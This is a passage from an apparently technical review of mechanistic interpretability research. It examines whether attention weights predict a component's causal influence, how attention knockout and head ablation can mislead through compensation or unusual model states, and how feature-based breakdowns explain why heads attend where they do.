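The researchers mean-ablated each of Laya's 448 attention heads and measured how much this reduced the lead of the option with the right name over the option with the right description. The rank correlation between a head's attention to the names and this effect was 0.01, so attention did not predict which heads mattered.

A head in layer 16 attends most to the names, giving them 74.8% of its attention, but it is not among the 20 heads with the largest effects. Of those 20, four give the names more than half of their attention. The other 16 give them less than 3%, and the one with the second-largest effect gives them almost none.

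Those 20 heads also suggest a weak link that the correlation does not show. Only 21 heads in the whole model give the names more than 30% of their attention, and four of them are in the top 20. We would expect about one if attention and effect were unrelated. A rank correlation weights all heads equally, including the hundreds that hardly affect the result, whose order may be largely noise. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because the heads' effects had a rank correlation of 0.65 with their effects in another version of Laya, fine-tuned on fewer kinds of questions.

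The two tests differ in more than whether they compare layers or heads, so their correlations don't establish that attention is a good guide to layers and a poor guide to heads. The window test cut only the connections from markers to their own names, in 64 heads at once, while the head test removed everything that one head does, at every position. A head can therefore have a large effect without any attention from markers to names, for example by changing the vectors at the names before the markers attend to them. A head that does attend from markers to names may have little effect because other heads do so too. The tests also measured different outcomes, with one counting answers and the other measuring scores.

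The researchers also removed all 16 heads of one layer at a time, so the scale can stay fixed while only the intervention changes.

| Measure | Layers |
|---|---|
| Names get the most attention | 5, 6, 13, 16, 17, 20 |
| Blocking attention to the names lowers name-following by at least 5 points | 13, 16, 17, 20 |
| Removing all the heads lowers name-following by at least 5 points | 0, 2, 10, 11, 12, 15 |

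The two interventions have no layer in common. If the test removed whole heads, attention to the names would also be a poor guide to a layer's effect. Layer 16, for example, contains heads that favour the name and heads that work against it, so removing them all may leave the balance much as it was. The correlation across heads could also hide a link between attention and effect, if some heads that attend strongly to names raise the score and others lower it. Blocking the markers' attention to the names in one head at a time would be a fairer test of the heads.

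Removing heads is also an imprecise way to stop a model from using a name. On two sets of options that the researchers had not used to choose heads, removing the 80 most influential heads reduced name-following from 75.0% to 29.4%, but accuracy with the original names fell to 41.9%. Blocking attention to the names in layers 14 to 17 reduced name-following more, to 19.4%, and left accuracy at 90%.

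Head ablation can also fail for technical reasons. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested it on GPT-2 Small with a task that requires copying a repeated word. One easy way to program the ablation is to set part of the layer's attention output to zero, but the output matrix has already mixed the heads by then, so this removes a little of many heads instead of all of one. The effects measured this way were almost unrelated to those of a correct ablation (correlation 0.057), and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads.

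Even correct ablations can mislead, because a mismatch between a head's attention and its measured effect can come from how the effect is measured. GPT-2 copied the right word 99.5% of the time, but accuracy could hide a loss of confidence that left the top word unchanged, so Huang measured the probability of the right word. Removing the five most important heads lowered this probability far more than removing random heads did, but Huang found no reliable evidence that these heads mattered more for copying than for an unrelated arithmetic task. *Deneb-Vritra* avoids the problem with accuracy by measuring scores.

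### An influential input with little attention

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, compared attention and effect for single inputs to a small transformer with two layers and about 500,000 parameters. The model classifies elliptic curves, which are equations of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. It distinguishes curves of rank 0, which have finitely many solutions in fractions, from curves of rank 1, which have infinitely many, with about 99% accuracy.

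The input for each curve is a sequence of 128 numbers, $a_1$ to $a_{128}$, scaled to similar sizes. For most primes $p$,

$$a_p = p + 1 - N_p$$

where $N_p$ is the number of points on the curve in arithmetic modulo $p$. The values at primes determine all the others, so we would expect a good classifier to concentrate on them. This is what the attention weights suggest. Konda trained 50 such models, and 198 of their 200 first-layer heads attended more to primes than to other positions.

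Attention was less informative about which primes matter. In one representative model, Konda patched the vector at each position from a rank-0 curve into a run on a rank-1 curve and measured how much of the output difference this restored. The table compares these effects with the attention from one first-layer head.

| Input | Share of the difference restored | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| $a_{31}$ | 0.034 | under 0.01 |
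| $a_{13}$ | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| $a_{19}$ | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| $a_{11}$ | under 0.01 | 0.101 |

The most influential input, $a_{31}$, gets less than 1% of this head's attention, while the input with the highest weight, $a_{11}$, has little influence. But an even spread over 129 positions would give each about 0.8%, so the low weight may mean only that the head doesn't give extra weight to $a_{31}$. Three other first-layer heads could also read $a_{31}$. The result for $a_{11}$ is harder to discount, because 11 and 13 get the most attention across both layers.

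Konda's coarse and fine results are compatible. Seven of the ten most influential positions are primes, as one would expect from the attention weights, but the weights do not correctly rank the primes by influence.

### Learned weights over earlier layers

A similar mismatch appears with weights of a different kind. The usual residual stream adds up the outputs of earlier layers equally, while a design called Attention Residuals learns how much of each to use. Raschka, in *Attention Residuals*, explains that these weights combine earlier outputs for the same token and leave the usual attention between positions unchanged. They are therefore not attention weights in the sense used so far, and they can't show which word a model uses. But they are also positive and add up to 1, which invites the same interpretation.

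*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) studied a model of this design with 0.6 billion parameters. The model had to look up a value in a short list, such as the word paired with "Alice", and choose among four candidates. Javadov grouped the earlier outputs into four sources, removed one source at a time, and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1. The table shows the results for the inputs to the feed-forward networks. The last column gives the average drop in the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability.

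| Source | Average weight | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Current block of layers | 0.603 | 1.25 |
| The token's initial vector | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Most recent finished block | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.083 | −0.19 |

The initial vector has less than half the weight of the current block but about five times the effect on this scale. In terms of probability, removing the initial vector typically made the right answer about 590 times less likely, compared with 3.5 times for the current block.

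Some of this mismatch may come from averaging the weights over all 28 layers, because nearly all of the initial vector's effect arises in the first third of the model. In the first four layers, the only sources are the initial vector and the current block, so the initial vector's share there may be much larger than 0.228. Comparing weight and effect at each depth would be fairer. Javadov also tested only one trained model of this kind, which chose the right answer 54% of the time.

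Larger models also use this design. Moonshot built it into its Kimi K3 language model, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, so researchers may be tempted to interpret such weights there too.

### How far this applies to large language models

Konda's model and Laya are good counterexamples to the idea that more attention always means more influence, but they can't show how often the idea fails in a large language model. Laya's inputs average 101 tokens, and its tokens can attend to later ones, so information can take paths that don't exist in a left-to-right model. Laya also makes its decision at markers inserted for that purpose. There is no reason to expect its layer numbers or correlations to hold elsewhere.

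Two studies measured attention in language models and tested it with a matching intervention. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) trained a single artificial input vector to make Llama 3.1 8B reproduce a given text. Placing the vector in front of the text lowered accuracy on HellaSwag from 62% to 41%. The vector also received 20 to 60% of the attention in some layers, so that attention looked like an obvious cause of the drop in accuracy.

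The layers that gave the vector the most attention were late ones, but using attention knockout to block it in any one of them had little effect. When Tarasov and colleagues blocked the vector from the first layer onwards, accuracy returned to normal after only the first several layers. When they worked backwards from the last layer, accuracy recovered only once they reached the early layers. Two smaller language models gave similar results.

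Here the mismatch is between layers. A difference in intervention can't explain it, because the knockout removed exactly the connections whose attention the researchers had measured. But the vector is not an ordinary word, and it stands in the first position, where language models tend to form an attention sink. Much of the late attention may therefore have gone to that position regardless of what the vector contained.

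Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, had more success with attention as a guide to heads. They studied eight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using questions such as whether a festival should choose a Chinese or a Caucasian American speaker on Feng Shui, or either. For each prompt they computed

$$S = \log \frac{P(\text{either})}{P(\text{first person}) + P(\text{second person})}$$

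and compared it with the value for a prompt in which neither person had a link to the topic. The average difference measures how strongly the model connects the topic with the related identity.

To find the heads responsible, they looked for ones whose attention from the identities to the topic differed between the two kinds of prompt. This gave two or three heads per model, all in layers 7 to 16. Blocking those heads' attention from the related identity to the topic weakened the connection by 9 to 23%. In the four instruction-tuned models, blocking it in random heads from the same layers had an average effect close to zero, and none of 400 random choices matched the effect of the selected heads.

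Floro and Benedetto acknowledge that this test is partly circular, because they chose the heads for responding to the same difference they then measured. But they did not choose the heads for the effect of blocking a particular connection. In the instruction-tuned models, blocking attention from the unrelated identity strengthened the connection by 5 to 6%. Their selection also differs from a ranking by attention mass, because they chose heads whose attention changes when the related identity is present. A head that attends heavily to the topic in every prompt would not qualify.

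## Information that passes outside attention, and what a knockout can miss

Most of the evidence against treating attention weights as a measure of influence comes from attention knockout, so that method needs checking too. A knockout can mislead if the information takes a route the knockout doesn't block, or if the rest of the model compensates for the loss. The first problem has become more common because many recent models are hybrids in which most layers move information between positions without attention weights.

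### Blocking one model's message to another

In October 2026, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, studied how one model's message changes another's answer. Three copies of a model first answer a question separately. Each then reads the other two replies and answers again. For a copy that first answered X and then read replies arguing for Y, the outcome measure is

$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X)$$

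at the last position. Batra and colleagues used attention knockout to stop every position after the messages from attending to the disagreeing ones, at every layer that has attention weights. To express the result as a share of the messages' influence, they also replaced those messages with neutral filler of the same length ("Let me work through this carefully", repeated) and computed

$$\text{removed} = \frac{m_{\text{normal}} - m_{\text{blocked}}}{m_{\text{normal}} - m_{\text{filler}}}$$

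| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with attention weights to block | 32 of 32 | 42 of 42 | 8 of 32 |
| Influence removed | 132% | 117% | 80% |
| 95% interval | 122–144% | 111–123% | 75–84% |

A share above 100% means that blocking the messages lowered $m$ more than replacing them with filler did. For example, if a message raises Llama's $m$ by 1 compared with filler, blocking it lowers $m$ by 1.32. Batra and colleagues interpret such shares simply as "all of the effect". The excess may come from the filler baseline, because filler still takes up some attention, while a mask sends all the freed attention to the remaining text, including the model's own earlier argument for X.

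In Llama and Gemma, the knockout had to remove essentially all of the message's influence, since information about the message can reach later positions only through attention. Those two results mainly confirm that the mask works. The Qwen result is more informative because the model's other 24 layers carry context in a recurrent state that the mask doesn't affect. About a fifth of the influence survived in Qwen, and the true remainder could be larger if the mask overshoots there as it did in the other two models. This remainder also doesn't measure how much of the influence the recurrent layers carry in a normal run, when both attention and the recurrent state are available and may carry the same information.

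Even where attention is the only route, most of the messages' influence reached the last position indirectly, through positions between the messages and the answer, much as other tokens helped Qwen3-8B copy a name. Blocking only the last position's attention to the messages removed about 20 to 30% of the influence when done at every layer, and almost none when done at any single layer. A layer profile measured from the last position would miss most of this indirect route.

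### What a recurrent layer does instead

The 24 recurrent layers in Qwen3.5-9B use a design called Gated DeltaNet. Such a layer doesn't look back at each earlier position. It keeps a matrix $S$ as a running memory and updates it at every token. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) gives the update and the output as

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

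The factor $\alpha_t$ scales down the old memory. The term in brackets erases part of what the layer had stored under the key $k_t$, and the last term stores the new value $v_t$ there. The query $q_t$ then reads from the whole memory. By the last position, the memory blends everything before it, so there is no list of attention weights to plot or cut.

Batra and colleagues looked for further evidence by patching. They described the other model as having either a strong or a poor track record, which changed how much its message counted. They copied the vectors at the description's tokens from a "strong" run into a "poor" run at one layer. At layer 12, this recovered 0.24 of the difference in Qwen but only 0.03 in Llama. By that layer, Llama's later positions had evidently received nearly all the information they used from the description, while Qwen's had not.

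This shows only that Qwen reads the description later. They take it as independent support for a recurrent route, but the later reading could also happen because only one layer in four has full attention.

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, tested the recurrent state directly in the same Qwen model. Each prompt lists eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and the model has to give the value for one key. The model first retrieves the value at layer 19, an attention layer where the last position gives 0.83 of its attention to the correct pair.

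Zeng and colleagues ran the model on two prompts with the same list but different questions, stopping before the last token. They copied the recurrent states of layers 16 to 18 from the first prompt to the second, then ran the model on the second prompt's last token. In 99% of cases, the model answered the first prompt's question. Copying only the input to those layers at the last position never had this effect. The requested key therefore reached the last position through the recurrent memory, and layer 19 used it to determine where to attend.

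In a hybrid model like this one, a layer profile covers only eight of the 32 layers. Its peak at layer 19 shows where the model looks up the value. But low attention to the word "mango" in the question wouldn't mean that the model doesn't use the word, since the recurrent layers can also carry information about it.

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), Endy, Grosbard and colleagues extended a kind of knockout to the recurrent layers of Mamba, a design without softmax attention. They rewrote each layer as a table of implied weights between positions and set chosen entries to zero, nine layers at a time. On 672 facts that all the models answered correctly, cutting the last position off from the subject did the most damage in middle-to-late layers, as in GPT-2. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) had reported that blocking a single connection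 in this way was difficult.

When Endy and colleagues cut the last position's connection to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They did not explain this. The cut probably did something other than remove information, which is a reason to be cautious when interpreting such cuts.

### Two ways to set a weight to zero

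Studies also differ in how they cut an attention connection. Geva and colleagues and Batra and colleagues mask the score before the softmax, while He and colleagues set the weight to zero after it. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each token's value vector has a single entry, 4, 1 and 2 respectively. The table shows the effect of cutting the connection to the first token.

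| | Weights | Sum of the weights | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Masked before the softmax | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Set to zero after the softmax | 0, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Masking doubles what the head copies from the other two tokens. Zeroing leaves those two contributions as they were, but the weights no longer sum to 1. If $a$ is the weight of the removed token, the outputs are related by

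$$h_{\text{masked}} = \frac{h_{\text{zeroed}}}{1-a}$$

The two outputs point in the same direction and differ only in length. In later layers this no longer holds exactly, because the two runs have already diverged. The lengths differ by about 5% when the removed token had a weight of 0.05, and by a factor of ten when it had a weight of 0.9. The choice therefore matters most for heads that focus on the removed token, which are often the heads of interest.

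The attention sink can reduce the effect of masking. In an earlier example, a name had a weight of 0.92 and the first token, which is the sink, had 0.05. Masking the name raises the first token's weight to about 0.6, so most of the freed weight goes to a token from which many heads copy almost nothing. The sink can't reduce the effect in this way when it is the masked token.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) disables heads in another way, by giving every visible token the same weight. The weights still sum to 1, and information can still pass from every visible token. The first token in the example would keep a weight of 0.33. This method tests whether it matters how the head distributes its weight among tokens, but not whether the model needs the information from one of them.

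### When the rest of the model compensates

Removing a connection that the model uses can still have little effect, because later components may compensate for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. They then compared the layer's direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the answer's logit, with its total effect, which is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced and all later layers can respond.

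The total effect was often smaller than the direct effect, though it should be at least as large if later layers also depend on the layer's output. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Knocking out a layer that directly adds 1.0 to the answer's logit could therefore lower that logit by only 0.3.

Some of the compensation came from attention. When McGrath and colleagues replaced layer 18 in one example, layer 20 contributed more. The rest came from late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer but now lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues caution against treating a component as unimportant just because removing it does little.

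The best-known case is GPT-2 Small's name movers, the three heads that copy "Mary" to the output in the sentences about John and Mary. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 of its original 2.57 logits, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

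Gong and colleagues prove that tests of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head. Their remedy is to measure each candidate head $u$ twice, once in the normal model and once after removing the main heads $\mathcal{S}$:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}\left(z_{\mathcal{S}} - z_{\mathcal{S} \cup \{u\}}\right) - \mathcal{E}\left(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}\right)$$

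Here $z$ stands for the model's logits with the heads in the subscript removed, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change. This score picked out the eight known backups with a result of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the result fell to 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general.

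Other researchers doubt that backups are dormant at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components work against the signal all the time, and that removing the signal only releases them. They studied four models that judge statements as true or false. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of the main signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer), and found that a later component's contribution is close to a straight line:

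$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

For example, a component whose own contribution is 1 and whose $\gamma$ is −3 contributes −2 in a normal run, so it opposes the answer. When the signal is absent, it contributes 1. It looks like a backup that has switched on, although the same rule determines its contribution in both runs.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components in these models. Of these, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. They had chosen components whose outputs relate to truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other components.

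*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related pattern in runs without a knockout. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, adjusting to how much that layer contributed. Some of the compensation seen after a knockout may be a by-product of this pattern, because a layer has less to reverse when the previous one contributes less. The pattern can't explain all compensation, since GPT-2 has backup heads but lacks it.

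Under either account, an ablation can understate what a component contributes in a normal run. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, different kinds of ablation also aren't directly comparable. Replacing a component's output with one from a prompt with the opposite answer sets $\lambda$ to about −1, which is twice as large a change as removing the signal.

Most of this evidence comes from removing whole heads or layers, and cutting a connection may have a different effect. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compared the two in Pythia-410M. Completely removing the heads that retrieve information from the prompt made selected backup heads contribute more on average. When the researchers cut only the retrieval heads' direct connections to those backups, the backups' contribution hardly changed or fell slightly.

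Attention knockout also allows a simpler kind of compensation. If it blocks attention to a name in only some layers, the model can still attend to the name in other layers.

Zeng and colleagues' work on Qwen3.5-9B shows that a knockout can leave accuracy unchanged even when the model uses the removed computation. When they removed the recurrent computation in layers 16 to 18, layer 19's attention to the right pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because attention layers 23 and 27 retrieved the value instead. Yet copying the state of layers 16 to 18 from another prompt changed 99% of the answers. The removal also reduced the right answer's lead over an alternative from 23.8 to 11.6 logits, too little to change any answers. In the smallest model of the same family, removing the corresponding layers reduced accuracy to 13%.

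### Unfamiliar states and the choice of measure

Any intervention can also put the model into a state it never reaches in normal use. Zhang and Nanda tested this for patching by comparing two ways to corrupt a prompt. One adds random noise to the subject's tokens, as in Meng and colleagues' causal tracing. The other replaces the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. In GPT-2 XL, the effect of patching peaked at the middle feed-forward networks, which suggests that they recall the fact, but the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced subjects.

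Zhang and Nanda found a likely reason in GPT-2 Small. With swapped names, the name movers attended just as sharply to the other name as they normally do to the correct one. With noise, their attention weight on the correct name fell from its usual 0.58 to 0.26, and the other name received 0.21. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers fully recovered the correct name's lead after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. The noise evidently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. A knockout raises the same concern, because it stops some positions from attending to an earlier word, which never happens in training.

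Some software tries to detect such states. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score text, compares each patched state with a sample of normal ones. It flags a state as harmful if it is unusually far from them and the patch also changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference. This rule is crude, because an unusual state can have a large effect for the right reason, but it identifies results that need a second test.

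The choice of measure also affects which components an experiment finds. Probability can hide components that work against the right answer, because it can't fall below zero. In Zhang and Nanda's runs with swapped names, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 before patching, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. They found only one of two known heads of this kind when they measured probability, but both when they measured the difference between the two names' logits.

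The choice of measure can also affect which tokens seem important. For factual recall with swapped subjects, restoring feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token had 4.33 times the effect of restoring them at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. The last token's special role therefore looks weaker on this evidence, though Geva and colleagues also found this role by blocking attention.

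Window width has a similar influence. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using a window only if the single-layer effects are small. Endy and colleagues used nine-layer windows throughout their main experiments. These windows covered 37.5% of the layers in their smallest models, which could explain why knockouts did much more damage in those models.

### What makes a knockout convincing

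A small knockout effect may understate a connection's importance, because compensation mostly hides effects. A large effect may come from general disruption, so interpreting it requires a control that disrupts the model about as much without cutting the connection in question.

As a control, Batra and colleagues blocked the last position's attention to a part of the model's own earlier reply that had as many tokens as the messages. This increased the messages' influence by 14% in Qwen and 20% in Gemma, so blocking that many tokens doesn't in itself weaken the influence. But a control should also match the attention mass of the blocked tokens, because that determines how much weight a mask redistributes. The question in *Deneb-Vritra* was a good control in this respect, since it received more attention than the names, and blocking it had little effect.

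Testing several window widths is better than testing one. Blocking attention in a narrow window of layers can locate an effect, but may find nothing if other layers do the same job. A wider window can overcome that redundancy, but it doesn't show which layers matter. Batra and colleagues would have found almost no influence through attention if they had blocked only the last position in one layer at a time.

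Patching that agrees with a knockout result supports it more than a second knockout would, because the two methods tend to fail in different ways. A knockout removes part of the model's computation, and the model may compensate for the loss or be disrupted by it. Patching inserts a state from a real run on another prompt. In *Deneb-Vritra*, both methods identified the same middle layers. When they disagree, as in the Qwen model that Zeng and colleagues studied, a likely reason is that the model compensated for the knockout.

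Researchers can test for compensation by holding the suspected backup components at their normal outputs during the ablation. When Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 Small, removing the name movers sharply reduced the correct name's lead. Holding every later component fixed would prevent all compensation but would also block every indirect route by which the removed information normally reaches the answer.

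## Explaining why a head attends where it does

A knockout can show that a head's attention to a name matters, but not why the head attended to it. The head might attend to "Sally" because Sally is the name of an aunt, or because it attends to any name. Attention weights would be much more informative if we knew which. Researchers at Anthropic have developed a way to tell such reasons apart, which makes the strongest case so far that attention can explain what a model does.

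### The score as a sum over pairs of features

The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector from the residual stream as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature is a direction that tends to be active in one kind of context, such as first names. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

An attention score multiplies a query by a key, and each comes from the vector at its own position. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, replace both vectors with their features and multiply out:

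$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, s_{ij} + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ at the attending position, $b_j$ is the activity of feature $j$ at the attended position, and $s_{ij}$ is how well the head's query and key matrices match the two. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives a version of the same formula and points out that $s_{ij}$ depends only on the model's weights, so it is the same in every prompt. The error terms cover what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

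Suppose a head gives "Sally" a score of 6.5, of which 4.5 comes from a pair of features about aunts' names and 2 from a pair about names in general. If the attention sink scores 5 and the other tokens are negligible, "Sally" gets a weight of 0.82. Without the aunt pair, its score would be 2 and its weight 0.05. The formula therefore lets us identify which pair of features made the head attend to "Sally".

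To find the heads worth explaining, Kamath and colleagues also compute how much each head contributes to a connection between a feature at one position and a feature at a later one:

$$\text{loading}_h = w_h\, m_h\, a_{\text{source}}\, a_{\text{target}}$$

Here $w_h$ is the attention weight, and $m_h$ is how strongly the head's value and output matrices turn the source feature into the target feature. This measure takes into account the direction of a contribution, which its length does not capture.

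### From "Aunt" to "Sally"

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's older model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues traced how it does this:

1. At the first "Sally", certain heads attend to the "Aunt" before it. A "first name" feature at "Sally" matches a "title before a name" feature at "Aunt". The heads copy information about the title, which marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt.
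2. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend back to "Sally". Their scores combine a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles.
3. These heads turn the "Sally" feature into a "say Sally" feature, which raises the probability of "Sally" as the next token.

They tested the second step on the 3 to 10% of heads with the highest loadings between the two tokens. In these heads, they weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only for computing attention scores, so the name was still available to copy. Even so, Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This test shows that these heads need to attend to "Sally", as a knockout would have, and also identifies a reason they do.

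Kamath and colleagues probably needed to change so many heads because later heads compensated by attending to "Sally" themselves. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many.

A single attention weight can also have several independent causes. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text ends in "Aunt Mary", Claude predicts "Sue". Features for "Mary" match features for "the token after Mary", and features for aunts' names separately match each other. The query's bias also matches general features of names, so these heads probably attend to names to some extent whatever the current token is. Part of the attention on a name may therefore be unrelated to the task in the prompt.

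### Attending for one reason and copying something else

The features that attract a head's attention can differ from the features it copies. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The heads that mattered attended to the tokens of option B because of a "correct answer" feature there, but they copied the letter. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) likewise warns that the features that matter for a head's output aren't necessarily the ones that determine its attention score.

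*correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that such features are the main mechanism. If the options come before the question, a model that processes text from left to right can't identify the correct option while processing them. Yet in three tests on Llama 3 models, nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer in either order. The largest of these models answered 98.6% of a set of science questions correctly when the question came first and 91.8% when it came last.

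This is good evidence that the models can work without a "correct answer" feature. It is weaker evidence that they don't use one when they can, because the same head can attend for different reasons in different prompts. The post acknowledges that its list of heads can't rule this out. Breaking down the scores of those heads in both kinds of prompt would test this more directly.

In another example, attention to the same word supported opposite answers. Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found one set of heads that attends from the colour to "banana" when the colour fits the fruit, and another that does so when it doesn't. They had expected Claude to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. When they suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of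 these heads, the first set attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

A layer profile could fail to show this. If one set of heads gains about as much attention to "banana" as the other loses, the average barely changes even though the answer flips.

### What the breakdown leaves out

The formula explains a single score, but the softmax computes each weight from the scores at all positions. If a pair of features adds 3 to every token's score, none of the weights change. Kamath and colleagues can also compute the scores at other positions, but they have to look through those scores by hand to find out why a head didn't attend there.

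Kamath and colleagues also left out the effect of position, which should matter when a text mentions several aunts. In the question about the war, error terms, which hold what the features don't capture, hid most of what came from other tokens, so they couldn't fully trace how the "correct answer" feature arose. Because of the autoencoder they chose, the effects they computed through feed-forward networks may hold only for the prompt they studied.

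*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) supports the basic idea with results from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, using a method without a feature dictionary. The method compares queries with keys that do or don't match on one chosen property, such as being a fruit, and uses the difference to find the part of the head's query and key vectors that encodes that property.

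In prompts that list items and ask for one category, swapping this part between the keys of two items moved some of the attention from one item to the other, much more than swapping a random part of the same size did. In prompts about which object is in which box, swapping both the part that encodes an object's identity and the part that encodes its place in the list moved most of the attention to another box. These parts correspond to the lexical and positional mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had described. But some of the scores remained unexplained, and the method only finds properties the researcher already thought to look for.

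### The same heads on ordinary text

A label such as "aunt head" is based on one kind of prompt. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for examining what a head does across a broad sample of text, and used it on heads from the same Claude model.

An ordinary induction head helps a model repeat text. At the second "Harry", it attends to the token that followed the first. One fuzzy version of this head does the same with rhymes. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", because a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matches one for a line break after an "ee" sound. It then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would, so only where it attends is unusual. A layer profile would count this as attention to punctuation, although the sound of the word before the line break determines where the head attends.

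The second head was already known from earlier work on how Claude decides when to start a new line. It attends from one line break to the previous one and helps compute the line's width. On ordinary text, it also does two unrelated things. It attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, as from "ability" to "interpret", and from the last three digits of a year to the first, as from "776" to "1". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, which supports treating them as distinct.

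Even with the features identified, Luger and colleagues couldn't fully predict this head's attention. The feature pairs suggested that it would respond to every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

The third head was one of those that select the answer to a multiple-choice question. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. In texts as different as dialogues and sentiment ratings, it matched content the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to produce such content. Each kind of text used different features, which are nearly unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues therefore think the head has one general behaviour, though they aren't fully convinced, because they examined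 only a handful of examples and couldn't describe the behaviour precisely enough to test it on the rest.

### What would count as an entity head

The fourth head that Luger and colleagues examined doesn't simply link related names, though it looks like an entity head because the tokens it attends to most are places, people and teams. The first hint came from a text about basketball, where it attended to Jason Kidd's surname from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team Kidd is best known for. In a follow-up sentence they wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" rather than "Modrić", although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. They then wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, when one of them is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with 20% expected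 by chance.

The head's query and key matrices produce this reversal. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have somewhat similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. Between the head's queries for countries and its keys for their own cities, the average is −0.47. The head therefore attends more to cities that fit the country less well, and calling it an entity head would leave out this pattern, which is the most important thing about it.

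The head can also attend to a token that carries information about an entity without naming one. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". The strongest feature pair linked Ivory Coast with Zambia. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08.

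This fits the idea that the head attends to places that don't belong together, but it can't be the whole explanation. With the other 51 African countries in the same position, the median weight was only 0.27. Many of the head's other examples didn't clearly follow the pattern, and some weren't about places.

Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behavior on broad text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. "Rarely" is their impression from earlier work and a few heads they chose to study, not a measured frequency. But *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) reached a similar view after examining every head in GPT-2 Small, and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles.

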